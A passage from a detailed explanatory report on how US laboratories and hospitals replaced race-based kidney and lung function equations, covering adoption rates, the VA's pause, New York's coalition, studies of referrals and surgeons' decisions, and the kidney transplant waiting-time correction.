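| 50 | CKD-EPI 2009 | 62 | 54 |
| 51 | CKD-EPI 2021 | 56 | 56 |
| 52 | CKD-EPI 2021 | 56 | 56 |

The Black man's eGFR appears to drop 6 points in a year, falling below the CKD threshold of 60, while the other man's appears to improve slightly. Neither man's creatinine changed, so both differences come from the formula.

Miller and colleagues calculated the change for adults aged 20 to 80 at several creatinine levels. Results fell by 6 to 15 percent for Black patients and generally rose for others, by up to 9 percent. The National Kidney Foundation's model notice to clinicians describes the new results as similar for most patients and more than 10 percent different for some, but omits the direction of the change for each group. A doctor who read only that notice could mistake a Black patient's lower result for worsening disease.

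Miller and colleagues advise laboratories not to plot results from the new equation on the same trend line as old ones. They also discourage reporting both results side by side, because two numbers may confuse readers and would keep the race-based calculation in use. Separating the results leaves doctors without a continuous record, though they can restore it for a single patient by entering the old creatinine values into the National Kidney Foundation's online calculator.

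Patients notice the change too. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) quotes a clinician whose patient would not accept that a lower eGFR could be good for her. The patient needed a couple of visits to understand that the whole system had changed, not just her own result.

In lung testing, changing the equations creates a false trend in percent predicted and the z-score, while the measurement in litres stays the same. The jump can be especially large at a hospital like Grady Memorial in Atlanta, where the laboratory also changed its equations for lung volume and gas transfer. In Russell and colleagues' recalculation, the share of tests with at least one abnormality rose by 18 percentage points, to nearly three-quarters.

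Russell and colleagues thought it impractical to alter completed tests. The laboratory instead added a message to its reports warning that recent changes in reference ranges may affect interpretation. For their study, they had recalculated thousands of old tests by entering the original measurements into an online calculator. A doctor can do the same for a single patient whose results seem to have worsened suddenly.

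### Why spirometers were harder to change

Clinics and hospitals run spirometry on their own machines, whose software includes the reference equation. Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* reports that there are thousands of lung laboratories and clinics across the United States. Nadia Stachowicz, a product manager at the spirometer maker Vyaire Medical, told the magazine that the company offers simple software patches for free. But laboratories with outdated Windows software need a full upgrade, and some have machines so old that they must replace them.

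Boston Medical Center had already planned to buy new equipment, but installing the new equations still took a year. Michael Ieong, who directs its lung laboratory, called the work "immense". Staff had to connect the machines to the electronic records and explain the change to the many specialists who use the results. The University of California, San Francisco, finished reprogramming its machines in March 2024, eleven months after the thoracic society's recommendation.

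Kidney testing is much more concentrated. According to Williams, the two largest commercial laboratory companies, Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, together handle more than 40 percent of American test volume. Labcorp switched in February 2022 and Quest in July, so two companies' decisions changed results for a large part of the country. Smaller kidney laboratories had a harder time, and Charles and colleagues mention limited budgets and computing staff.

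Kidney laboratories were also under more pressure to change equations than lung function laboratories. The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Recommendations to Aid in Adoption of New eGFR Equation* urged all laboratories to switch "as quickly as feasible", and the OPTN's ban on race-based calculations in July 2022 gave hospitals with transplant programmes a firm reason to switch. The thoracic society could only recommend a change, and some federal programmes still required race-based spirometry.

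### How quickly each change spread

The available figures count different things, including laboratories, test reports and doctors' answers about their own hospitals.

| Date | What the figure counts | Share using the new approach |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | US clinical laboratories, kidney | 30% |
| October 2022 | Recent kidney results in a large records database | 70% |
| March 2023 | US clinical laboratories, kidney | 66% |
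| Late 2023 | Institutions of 47 pulmonary division directors | 66% |
| February–May 2024 | Lung specialists reporting on their own laboratories | 54% |
| Early 2025 | Michigan hospital laboratories, kidney | 87% |

Genzen and colleagues conducted the two national kidney surveys. In the first, 76.9 percent of responding laboratories knew about the new equations, according to the American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*, but only 30.3 percent had adopted them. A year later, adoption had more than doubled.

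The share of patients affected rose faster than the share of laboratories using the new equation because the largest laboratories switched early. Williams reports that by late October 2022, CKD-EPI 2021 accounted for 70 percent of recent laboratory reports in Epic Cosmos, a database covering 167 million American patients. Five months later, the second survey found that 66 percent of laboratories used it.

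The second part of the kidney recommendation, wider use of cystatin C, spread much more slowly. Only 7.3 percent of laboratories in the 2023 survey had adopted the combined creatinine and cystatin C equation. Few laboratories measure cystatin C themselves. Most send the sample elsewhere, and Miller and colleagues note that it is difficult to combine another laboratory's result with an earlier creatinine value.

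The most recent figure on adoption of the new kidney equation comes from the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026). In a survey that began in January 2025, 5 of 38 hospital laboratories had not adopted CKD-EPI 2021. Only 42 of the 103 laboratories contacted responded, and those that had not adopted the equation may have been less likely to respond.

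A laboratory can stop using race without adopting the 2021 equation. NorDx, which switched to the 2021 equation on 24 June 2025, had been using the MDRD equation with the race term removed. Its results were already race-neutral, but they differed from those most other laboratories would have reported for the same patients.

*Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 66 clinicians, nearly all of them lung specialists at academic hospitals. Of those who answered the question, 54 percent said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation, 30 percent said it used a race-specific one and 16 percent did not know. Excluding those who did not know, the race-neutral share is 64 percent, close to the 66 percent that the division directors had reported a few months earlier. The 54 percent figure is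 therefore not evidence that hospitals were going back to the old equations.

Lung laboratories seem to have reached 66 percent adoption in six months, while kidney laboratories took eighteen. But the lung surveys mostly cover academic hospitals and include hardly any small clinics with old spirometers. Brems and colleagues expect academic hospitals to adopt such recommendations sooner than others.

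The answers about lung function also date from early 2024, although the study came out in February 2026. In March 2026, Nicole Ramsey, an allergy specialist at Mount Sinai in New York, told HCPLive that outdated machines and software were still barriers (*Race-Neutral Spirometry Gains Support as Standard Practice, With Nicole Ramsey, MD, PhD*, 2026).

### The pause in the veterans' hospitals

The VA, which runs the largest health system in the United States, has required race-neutral eGFR since April 2022. Its lung laboratories began a similar change with a pilot in Chicago in 2022. About 30 percent had switched by January 2024, when the VA paused the rollout, according to Harvard Public Health.

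The VA stopped because of the 2023 experiment in which surgeons recommended less extensive lung cancer surgery for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results. David Au, a lung specialist who directs a VA centre for care and payment, called the finding "alarming". The VA had worked to end racial disparities in lung cancer treatment, and he feared the new equation would "induce new health care disparities that the organization had already resolved".

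The experiment gave the VA a reason for caution but did not show that patients would be harmed. The surgeons judged a hypothetical patient, so the study could not measure survival or complications.

Pausing partway also left the VA with two standards in one health system, with plans to monitor the laboratories that had already switched. A Black veteran could blow the same volume of air at two VA hospitals and get a normal result at one and an abnormal result at the other. However, the VA can now compare surgery rates and outcomes under the two equations.

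Au hoped to complete the VA's review of the evidence in 2025. In February 2026, Brems and colleagues mentioned the pause but no restart, and as of early December the VA does not appear to have announced whether it will resume or abandon the change. The outcome also matters for veterans' disability payments, which depend partly on spirometry.

### New York City's coalition

In 2021 the New York City health department created the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms to help hospitals make such changes together. Ten health systems, six of them safety-net systems, took part in its first phase, which ended in November 2023. Each chose at least one of three targets: the kidney equation, the lung equation, or a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally. That calculator had lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Latina women.

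The department held regular meetings, supplied planning templates and helped hospitals that ran into difficulties. All six health systems working on the kidney equation had switched by the end of the phase. Of the three working on the lung equation, one had switched in at least one hospital, and the other two had their leaders' support but were waiting for new spirometers. Buying the machines required approval from clinical, finance and operations managers, and safety-net hospitals had little money to spare.

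Some hospitals were also unwilling to change their lung equation before the American Thoracic Society did. Coalition members met with the society and signed an open letter urging it to act. The NYC Health Department credits this campaign with compelling the society to remove race. That probably overstates the campaign's influence, since the society had begun its own review in 2021 and several new studies appeared before it decided.

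Health systems can also drop a race-based equation without installing its replacement, as the birth calculator shows. None of the seven health systems working on it still used the version with race and ethnicity, but only three had added the new version to their electronic records. Two discouraged use of the new version because they considered it still biased, and two rarely used any calculator. The group shifted its focus to how doctors discuss the choice with patients.

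The coalition's own effect is uncertain because the health department evaluated its own programme without a comparison group, and laboratories across the country were switching kidney equations during the same period. But members said that meetings and shared deadlines kept them working on the change when staff were short and nobody had paid time for it.

Hospitals made less progress on learning what happened to patients. Thirteen of the 16 project teams submitted a plan to evaluate the change, with measures such as referrals to kidney specialists, time to transplant listing and prescriptions for lung disease. Only seven submitted a plan for informing and involving patients. By late 2023 most health systems were still evaluating their changes, and the few that had shared results with the department had mostly shared anecdotes.

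## Checking whether clinicians acted differently

A new equation helps or harms a patient only if somebody acts on the result. Some researchers have asked clinicians what they think of the change, and others have asked what they would do for a hypothetical patient. Health records provide the most direct evidence because they show what clinicians did after the switch. But records also reflect everything else that changed in the same years, while an experiment can isolate the effect of the equation.

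Most of the evidence on kidney care comes from records, while the evidence on lung care comes from one experiment and a few surveys. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared what doctors did before and after a lung laboratory switched to an equation without race. Russell and colleagues, for example, recalculated test results at Grady Memorial Hospital but did not track what doctors did next.

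### Referrals and visits at Stanford

Stanford Health Care, a health system in the San Francisco Bay Area, switched to CKD-EPI 2021 on 1 December 2021. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more Black patients went to kidney specialists after the switch. It used the records of 547,194 adults, 24,373 of them Black, who had a creatinine or cystatin C test at Stanford between January 2019 and September 2023.

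For each three-month period, the researchers counted referrals to kidney specialists and visits to the system's 12 kidney clinics. They divided each count by the number of patients who had any visit to Stanford in that period.

Doctors did not have to do anything differently to get the new results, because the computer calculated eGFR automatically. Cusick and colleagues checked which equation it had used by recalculating the stored results with each common equation and looking for the closest match. The closest match was CKD-EPI 2009 for 86 percent of visits with an eGFR result before the switch, and CKD-EPI 2021 for 87 percent afterwards.

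The new equation lowered Black patients' eGFR by 10 percent on average and moved 18 percent of their measurements to a more severe stage. It raised other patients' eGFR by 5 percent and moved 12 percent of their measurements to a milder stage. The table shows the quarterly rates of referrals and visits after the switch, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rate per 10,000 patients | With CKD-EPI 2021 | Estimated without the switch |
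|---|---|---|
| Referrals, Black patients | 34 (29–39) | 38 (28–53) |
| Referrals, other patients | 20 (19–21) | 21 (19–23) |
| Visits, Black patients | 188 (175–201) | 189 (165–218) |
| Visits, other patients | 102 (100–104) | 100 (96–104) |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. If doctors had responded to the lower results, referrals of Black patients should have risen, but estimated referrals were slightly lower than they would have been without the switch.

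### How the researchers estimated referrals without the switch

The right-hand column is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if Stanford had kept the old equation. Cusick and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which measures the trend before a change and checks whether later results depart from it. Their model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, and in its usual form it reads:

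log(rate) = β0 + β1 × T + β2 × A + β3 × X

T is the number of quarters since the start of the study, so β1 captures any rise or fall that was already under way. A represents the switch and is 0 before December 2021, then 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 at three, six and nine months, and 1 after that, because some clinics took up to nine months to change. X is the median number of days between a referral and the visit, a measure of how busy the kidney clinics were.

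The researchers fitted the β values to 18 quarters of data, seven of them after the switch. To estimate the rate without the switch, they set A to 0 in those seven quarters and left everything else unchanged. For referrals of Black patients, this gives 38 per 10,000, compared with 34 when A has its actual values.

The rate ratio, e^β2, measures the effect of a complete switch. For referrals of Black patients it was 0.84, meaning 16 percent fewer referrals. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.57 to 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from 43 percent fewer referrals to 23 percent more.

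The interval is wide because few Black patients were referred each quarter. Stanford saw about 11,700 Black patients in an average quarter, so a rate of 34 per 10,000 means about 40 referrals, and the difference between 34 and 38 per 10,000 is about five referrals. A large increase in referrals of Black patients is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

The estimate for visits is more precise, with a rate ratio of 0.99 and an interval from 0.83 to 1.17. But visits change slowly when referrals change, because many are repeat appointments for patients already in specialist care.

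The median wait to be seen at a kidney clinic after a referral also rose, from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023. Longer waits could have discouraged doctors from referring patients, so the model adjusts for waiting time. This adjustment could hide an effect of the new equation if the equation led to more referrals and so lengthened the wait, but the rate ratio without the adjustment is almost the same, at 0.85.

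Cusick and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming shorter and longer phase-in periods and an immediate change. They also accounted for the number of clinicians in the kidney clinics and for seasonal patterns. They found no significant change in any version.

These checks cannot make up for the lack of a comparison group. The estimate is valid only if the trend before December 2021 would have continued, but much of that trend was measured during the COVID-19 pandemic, when referral patterns were unusual. Comparison with a similar health system that kept the old equation for longer would have shown whether referrals were changing anyway. Stanford's records also leave out care that patients received elsewhere, and the race in a record may not be the one the patient would report.

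### Why referrals may not have changed

Doctors had no reason to act on many of the stage changes. Among Black patients' measurements that changed stage, 55 percent moved from stage 1 to stage 2. In both stages eGFR is 60 or higher, which does not count as CKD without other signs of kidney damage. Another 25 percent fell below 60, and only 6 percent moved from stage 3 to stage 4, where eGFR is below 30 and a patient is more likely to need a specialist.

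Multiplying these shares by the 18 percent that changed stage shows that the new equation moved about 4.5 percent of Black patients' measurements below 60 and about 1 percent below 30. The share of patients affected is probably smaller, because people with kidney disease have more tests than healthy people. Many patients near 30 may already have had a kidney specialist.

Doctors consider albumin in the urine, diabetes, blood pressure and heart disease as well as eGFR. Cusick says in Stanford University's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that "decision-making is not guided by eGFR alone". If a patient's eGFR falls from 62 to 58 only because the formula changed, and nothing else about the patient is worrying, a doctor can reasonably leave the treatment plan unchanged. An unchanged referral rate therefore does not necessarily mean that doctors ignored the new results.

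Black patients at Stanford were already more likely than others to see a kidney specialist. Over the whole study, they averaged 33 referrals and 167 visits per 10,000 patients per quarter, compared with 19 and 96 for other patients. Cusick and colleagues cite earlier research that also found higher rates of specialist kidney care among Black patients than White patients. They conclude that the causes of racial disparities in kidney disease lie largely outside the clinic, in income, insurance, neighbourhood conditions and discrimination.

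The Stanford study cannot confirm that conclusion because it measured only referrals and visits. Black patients' higher rates of both do not show that they were getting enough specialist care either, because they develop kidney failure more often. The same equation might have a visible effect at a hospital where much more than 5 percent of patients are Black, or where Black patients rarely see a specialist.

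Stanford's switch left every decision to the doctor, which may also matter. The OPTN instead required transplant programmes to restore the waiting time Black candidates had lost, and those candidates' transplant rate then rose, according to Boston Medical Center.

Cusick and colleagues did not look at prescriptions or transplant eligibility. They also left out kidney failure because they did not expect a measurable change within two years.

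### Earlier diagnosis in national records

Patients could reach a specialist sooner even if the number of referrals stayed the same. *Impact of Race-Free eGFR on Racial Disparity* (Gunderman, Fricker and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured the time to a first kidney clinic visit, citing evidence that an early visit is associated with slower disease progression and lower costs. Stanford's quarterly rates do not measure how ill patients were when they arrived.

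National records suggest that doctors began diagnosing CKD earlier, but the new equation explains little of the change. *Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosed Earlier, Especially in Black Patients* (Bartelt, Piff and colleagues, 2023) examined 472,634 patients first diagnosed with CKD between 2018 and 2022. The study comes from Epic Research, part of the company whose records software many American hospitals use. The researchers calculated every patient's eGFR at diagnosis with the same race-free formula, so the change of equation could not create a false trend.

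Average eGFR at diagnosis rose from 53.7 in January 2018 to 55.9 in December 2022, which means patients had slightly better kidney function when diagnosed. Among Black patients, the average rose from 52.3 in 2018 to 55.2 in 2022.

Patients' eGFR at diagnosis rose in every racial and ethnic group, which suggests that the new equation was not the main cause of earlier diagnosis. The equation should have led to earlier diagnosis for Black patients and later diagnosis for everyone else, because it raises non-Black patients' reported eGFR. eGFR at diagnosis was also higher in 2021 than in 2018, although the national task force did not recommend the new equation until September 2021.

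Bartelt and colleagues point to another possible cause, a July 2019 presidential order that encouraged preventive kidney care and changed how the government pays for treatment. Some hospitals had also dropped the race coefficient as early as 2017. The rise was about 2.9 points among Black patients and 2.2 points overall, so less than a point of it was specific to Black patients.

Truveta, a data company that provides access to records from a group of American health systems, studied what happened after diagnosis. *Time to Hyperkalemia and Other Outcomes Post-Implementation* (Baker, Goodwin Cartwright and colleagues, 2024) followed 261,774 people for up to a year after their first CKD diagnosis. It compared people diagnosed in 2021 with those diagnosed in 2022, after the recommendation changed, and adjusted for factors such as age, income and other illnesses.

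The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an outcome occurred in the two groups. A value below 1 means the outcome was less common among people diagnosed in 2022.

| Outcome within a year of diagnosis | Share of all patients | Hazard ratio, 2022 against 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| High blood potassium | 54.0% | 0.83 (Black), 0.78 (other) |
| Prescription for a potassium-lowering drug | 2.0% | 0.87 |
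| Doubling of creatinine | 0.9% | 0.74 |
| Surgery to prepare a blood vessel for dialysis | 0.1% | 0.67 |

Baker and colleagues suggest that the new equation may have led to earlier diagnosis, but they grouped patients by year of diagnosis, not by the equation the laboratory used. Fewer than a third of American laboratories had adopted the new equation by March 2022, which means many patients in the 2022 group had their eGFR calculated with the old equation.

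The pattern by race does not fit the explanation either. Under the new equation, newly diagnosed Black patients should have been healthier than before, and other newly diagnosed patients sicker. Instead, both groups did better, and high potassium improved more among patients who were not Black. Alternatively, people who missed appointments in 2020 because of the pandemic may have been diagnosed in 2021, when their disease was more advanced.

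Even if doctors did diagnose patients earlier, these results would not show that the patients benefited. Someone diagnosed at an earlier stage is less likely to have a serious complication in the following year, whether or not treatment improves.

The potassium figure is also hard to believe. It implies that more than half of newly diagnosed patients developed high blood potassium within a year, yet only 2 percent received a drug to lower it. The definition relied on laboratory values and probably counted many borderline or unreliable results. The estimate for dialysis surgery is based on only 330 people.

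Everyone who wrote the Truveta study worked for Truveta. Neither Truveta nor Epic has an obvious reason to prefer one kidney equation over another, but both benefit from showing that their databases can be used to answer medical questions.

There is especially little evidence on prescribing. Prescriptions for potassium-lowering drugs are a poor measure of the equation's effect, because doctors prescribe them in response to a potassium test. Drugs with eGFR cut-offs, such as metformin, are more relevant, but Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues calculated only who would be eligible for them.

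### The same lung cancer patient with three different results

Most of the evidence that a new lung equation could change treatment comes from an experiment that Bonner and colleagues published in 2023. That experiment contributed to the VA's pause. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) reports that the VA also wanted more evidence on the projected changes in disability payments.

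Bonner's team first examined hospital records from one state, where 15 of the 16 hospitals that performed lung cancer surgery on Black patients used race-corrected lung tests. Among 473 Black patients at those hospitals, a race-neutral equation would have lowered FEV1 before surgery by an average of 9.2 percentage points. It would have lowered the FEV1 expected after surgery, which surgeons use to judge risk, by 7.6 points.

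The team then randomly assigned 225 American chest surgeons to read one of three versions of a case, which differed only in the equation used for the lung function results. The surgeons said how risky they thought surgery would be and whether they would recommend a lobectomy, the removal of a whole lobe of the lung.

| Equation used | FEV1 expected after surgery, percent predicted | Surgeons recommending lobectomy (95% confidence interval) |
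|---|---|---|
| GLI equation for African American patients | 49% | 79.2% (69.8–88.5) |
| GLI equation for other or multiracial patients | 45% | 61.7% (51.1–72.3) |
| Race-neutral | 42% | 52.8% (41.2–64.3) |

The share of surgeons recommending lobectomy was 26 percentage points lower with the race-neutral result than with the race-corrected one. The surgeons were assigned at random, so the different lung results most likely explain the gap. The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error.

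The drop in the case from 49 to 42 percent is fairly large, because it requires the expected value to rise by about 17 percent. For the 55-year-old man in the Cleveland Clinic's example, the expected value rose by about 11 percent, which would have lowered a result of 49 percent to 44. The effect on surgeons might be smaller for a patient like him.

The surgeons also had less information than they would have in a hospital. AJMC's *Elimination of PFTs Might Worsen Disparities for African American Patients* notes that they could not ask for further tests, such as an exercise test. They may therefore have given the lung result more weight than usual. A small share of the invited surgeons took part, so the percentages may not represent the profession, but this does not undermine the comparison between the three groups.

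The patient's lungs were the same in all three versions, so surgeons were either too willing to operate in the first or too cautious in the third. The experiment cannot show which. *Association of Preoperative Lung Function With Complications* found that neither kind of equation predicted complications better, so a fall from 49 to 42 percent caused only by the equation is not by itself a good reason to withhold surgery.

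Bonner supports removing race from the lung function test but warns that the consequences for surgery differ from those for medical care. In Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests*, Bonner says the new numbers could lead surgeons to believe that patients face a higher risk after an operation. Black patients, who already receive less surgery for lung cancer, might then receive even less.

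Vyas and Levy agree that researchers should monitor surgery rates but argue that any fall would be due to hospitals explaining the new equation poorly to surgeons, not to a flaw in the equation. They recommend switching now because they see clear evidence that race-specific equations delay diagnosis and treatment for Black patients. Both belong to a group within the American Thoracic Society that promotes equity in lung testing.

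Their distinction is sound for the equation itself, since a measurement can be valid even if people misread it. But a patient who loses a potentially curative operation is harmed whichever explanation is right, so their argument also gives hospitals a reason to prepare surgeons before switching equations. Vyas and Levy also overstate the evidence when they say that Black patients newly labelled abnormal lose lung function faster, because that difference was not statistically significant in the Massachusetts study they cite.

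The findings from the surgeons' experiment and the Stanford study are compatible. A small fall in eGFR is one of several reasons to consider a referral, and most of the changes at Stanford were in people with mild disease or none. The surgeons in the experiment were considering a patient close to the limit for a major operation and had little other information. Comparing surgery rates before and after a switch in equations would show which situation is closer to ordinary lung cancer care.

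### What lung specialists think and know

Lung specialists' opinions seem to have changed quickly. In a 2021 survey of trainees and programme directors, before the American Thoracic Society's recommendation, most favoured race-specific equations. By early 2024, 9 percent of the specialists surveyed by Brems and colleagues wanted to use race-specific equations alone, while 64 percent favoured race-neutral ones. The two surveys covered different groups, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

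Brems and colleagues sent their survey to 231 clinicians connected with two lung charities, and 66 (29 percent) replied. Only one respondent worked in a community practice and only one was Black. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply.

Respondents rated possible replacements for race-specific equations on a scale from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable).

| Option | Median rating |
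|---|---|
| GLI Global or GLI-Other for everyone | 4 |
| A future equation with other patient factors, such as sitting height | 4 |
| Reporting both race-specific and race-neutral results | 3 |
| A method without a reference equation, such as FEV1Q | 3 |
| The White equation for everyone | 2 |

When asked for the greatest advantage of race-neutral equations, 48 percent of respondents mentioned equity, fairness or bias, and 40 percent mentioned more accurate results or diagnoses. The most common concern, raised by 25 percent, was that the new equations would misclassify patients. Few mentioned the VA's two concerns, cancer surgery and disability payments.

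Respondents whose laboratory had already switched to race-neutral equations had about five times the odds of favouring them. Brems and colleagues suggest that other clinicians may accept the change once they have experience with it. Respondents who already favoured the new equations may also have helped bring them in, since more than half interpreted tests for a laboratory and eight directed one.

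More survey respondents supported the change than understood it. One question was how percent predicted FEV1 would compare in a White patient and a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. If both patients have the same FEV1 in litres, a race-specific equation gives the Black patient a higher percentage, and a race-neutral equation gives both the same percentage. Of the 63 people who answered, 60 percent were right about race-specific equations, 81 percent about race-neutral ones, and only 51 percent about both.

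The two questions were not a validated test of knowledge, and some people may have misread them. But 88 percent of respondents interpreted lung tests at least once a week. If half of them could not predict how the two kinds of equation differ, some doctors will probably mistake a change of equation for a change in a patient's lungs. Primary care doctors and surgeons, who use these results but interpret fewer tests, may find the difference even harder to predict.

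A teaching study at the University of Washington shows how little some of these other doctors knew. *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* (Bhatia-Lin, Bhakta and colleagues, 2025) tested an hour-long online class for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The class ran a few months after the thoracic society's recommendation, before the local laboratories had switched. The 45 participants heard how race entered the equations and used an online calculator to interpret the same test with both kinds of equation.

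Before the class, 78 percent of those who completed the test answered "I don't know" when asked how race-specific equations differ from race-neutral ones. Afterwards, 72 percent correctly answered that race-specific equations underdiagnose restriction in Black patients. Many were also surprised to learn that z-scores, not percent predicted, define an abnormal result.

The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Only 62 percent of those who took the first test took the second, and people who learned little may have been less likely to stay for it. The residents took the second test immediately after the class, so it does not measure what they remembered later.

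The residents also worked as primary care doctors, and the final question was how the new equations would affect their own patients. Most recognised that the change could cause both overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis, and one wrote that the measurements are "a tool, not the ultimate decision maker". Others expected only benefits, including one who wrote only "More equity!" Bhatia-Lin and colleagues did not check how the residents later treated patients.

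## Correcting past decisions on the kidney transplant list

Transplant programmes, unlike the doctors at Stanford, had to act on the change of equation. In January 2023 the OPTN required every US kidney transplant programme to search old records for Black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the race coefficient, and to apply to restore the lost time. By June 2025 more than 21,000 candidates had received credit.

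### How waiting time starts

About 92,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, roughly 27,000 of them Black, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). Priority for a deceased donor's kidney depends largely on how long a person has waited, the transplant researcher Jesse Schold explains in an interview in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). The wait averages three to five years and is much longer in some parts of the country.

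The OPTN's rule for adults appears in a briefing to its board by Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*. Waiting time starts on the earliest of these dates:

- the day the candidate joins the list, if their GFR is already 20 or lower
- the day their GFR falls to 20, if that happens after they join
- the day they began regular dialysis, even if they joined the list later

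A programme can register a patient sooner, but the patient gains no waiting time until they meet one of these conditions.

Poff gives the example of a candidate whose eGFR was 22 with the race coefficient and 19 without it. A doctor who used 22 could not start the candidate's waiting time until the kidneys got worse or dialysis began. The length of the delay depended on how fast the kidneys were failing. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,658 Black adults with CKD, found that patients reached an eGFR below 20 sooner if the equation left out the coefficient. Obayemi and colleagues cite modelling that put the median delay at 1.9 years.

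### The search through old records

The OPTN's board unanimously approved the correction on 5 December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is the non-profit that operates the OPTN under a federal contract. Some later accounts wrongly date the policy to December 2023, or to July 2022, when the separate ban on race-based calculations began.

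Each programme had until 3 January 2024 to complete four steps:

1. Tell every candidate on its kidney list, of any race, about the policy.
2. Look for an old blood test in which a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race coefficient and would have been 20 or lower without it.
3. Send the OPTN both versions of that eGFR, with the signature of the candidate's physician or surgeon.
4. Submit a statement, signed by the programme's director, that it had notified all candidates and applied for everyone eligible.

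The OPTN then backdated the candidate's waiting time to the date of the old test, even if the candidate had joined the list years later.

Hospitals had to search for the affected candidates because the OPTN could not identify them. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, the OPTN does not collect data on which equation a programme used. It also records an eGFR only if it is 20 or lower (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*), so it never had the higher results that had delayed candidates.

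The committees that designed the policy first planned to make the search voluntary, because they expected large programmes to object to the work. Public commenters strongly favoured a requirement, so that a patient's credit would not depend on which hospital had listed them. The working group also wanted each programme to submit a full list of the Black candidates it had found eligible or ineligible. Requiring the lists would have meant another round of public comment, so the committees settled for the director's signed statement. Without those lists, it is much harder to tell how many eligible people the programmes missed.

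If an old laboratory report showed both versions of the eGFR, a programme could submit it as proof. Otherwise it could recalculate the old result with any race-neutral equation. The method can decide whether a patient gets credit. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.3 mg/dL, CKD-EPI 2009 gives 23 with the race coefficient and just under 20 without it, so an old report with both figures qualifies him. CKD-EPI 2021, which laboratories now use, gives 21, which would not. Accepting old reports therefore makes the policy slightly more generous than relying on the 2021 equation alone.

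### Stricter rules from September 2025

Programmes must still assess every newly registered candidate. In 2024 the OPTN's compliance committee concluded that programmes needed clearer instructions, and new rules took effect on 10 September 2025.

Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), each programme must have a written protocol for confirming a candidate's race, notifying candidates and looking for old test results. The protocol must name the sources staff will check, and staff must record their findings in the candidate's medical record. Programmes must tell every candidate that waiting-time credit exists and whether they qualify. If a programme applies for credit for a candidate, it must also tell them the outcome within ten business days of receiving it.

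Programmes had until 11 September 2026 to send the new notices to everyone registered since 4 January 2024. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports that every OPTN committee that commented, except the one representing patients, opposed this retrospective requirement or raised concerns about it. They argued it would take staff away from other work. The Minority Affairs Committee kept the requirement because some programmes may not have been telling candidates whether they qualified.

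The committee decided against a standard list of sources because programmes differ in size and record systems. A programme might therefore check outside laboratories and dialysis centres, or write a much shorter list and still comply.

### The national study

Rohan Khazanchi and his colleagues published a national evaluation of the policy in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. They analysed OPTN data from January 2022 to June 2025 on 181,314 adults actively waiting for a kidney, 56,344 of them Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates received waiting-time credit, totalling 51,061 years. The average credit was 2.4 years and the median was 1.7 years. The middle half of the credits ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 years, and the largest was 21.2 years.

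The researchers used an interrupted time series, as in the Stanford study, but they also had a comparison group of candidates who were not Black and so could not receive credit. If transplants had become more common overall, rates should have jumped in both groups. The table gives the results in transplants per 1,000 listings, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Change when the policy began | Monthly trend afterwards |
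|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
| All other candidates | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.7) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

News reports give the change for other candidates as 0.6, without a minus sign, but the confidence interval is centred on a small decrease. Either way, the change is not statistically significant.

Transplant rates rose for Black candidates, both those on dialysis and those who had not yet started it. The increase came from deceased donors' kidneys, while the rate of transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This fits the policy, because waiting time affects who is offered a deceased donor's kidney, whereas living donors usually give to someone they know.

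The later decline adds up to about 3 transplants per 1,000 listings over 30 months, more than half of the initial gain. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the rate flattened because the policy repaid a debt that "has now been restored". The effect of a one-time credit could well fade, but the rate fell just as fast among other candidates, who had no credit, so something else probably contributed.

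### Other possible causes of the increase

The ban on race-based calculations took effect less than six months before the credit policy, and it also helped Black candidates. Howell compared the year before the ban with the year after it. The share of new Black candidates whose waiting time began with dialysis fell from 61.4 to 55.4 percent, while the share who already qualified by a laboratory result when they joined the list rose from 36.3 to 42.3 percent. Black recipients were also more likely to get a kidney before they needed dialysis. Khazanchi's team had only 12 months of data from before the credit policy, and the ban took effect in the middle of that period, so the effects of the two policies are difficult to separate.

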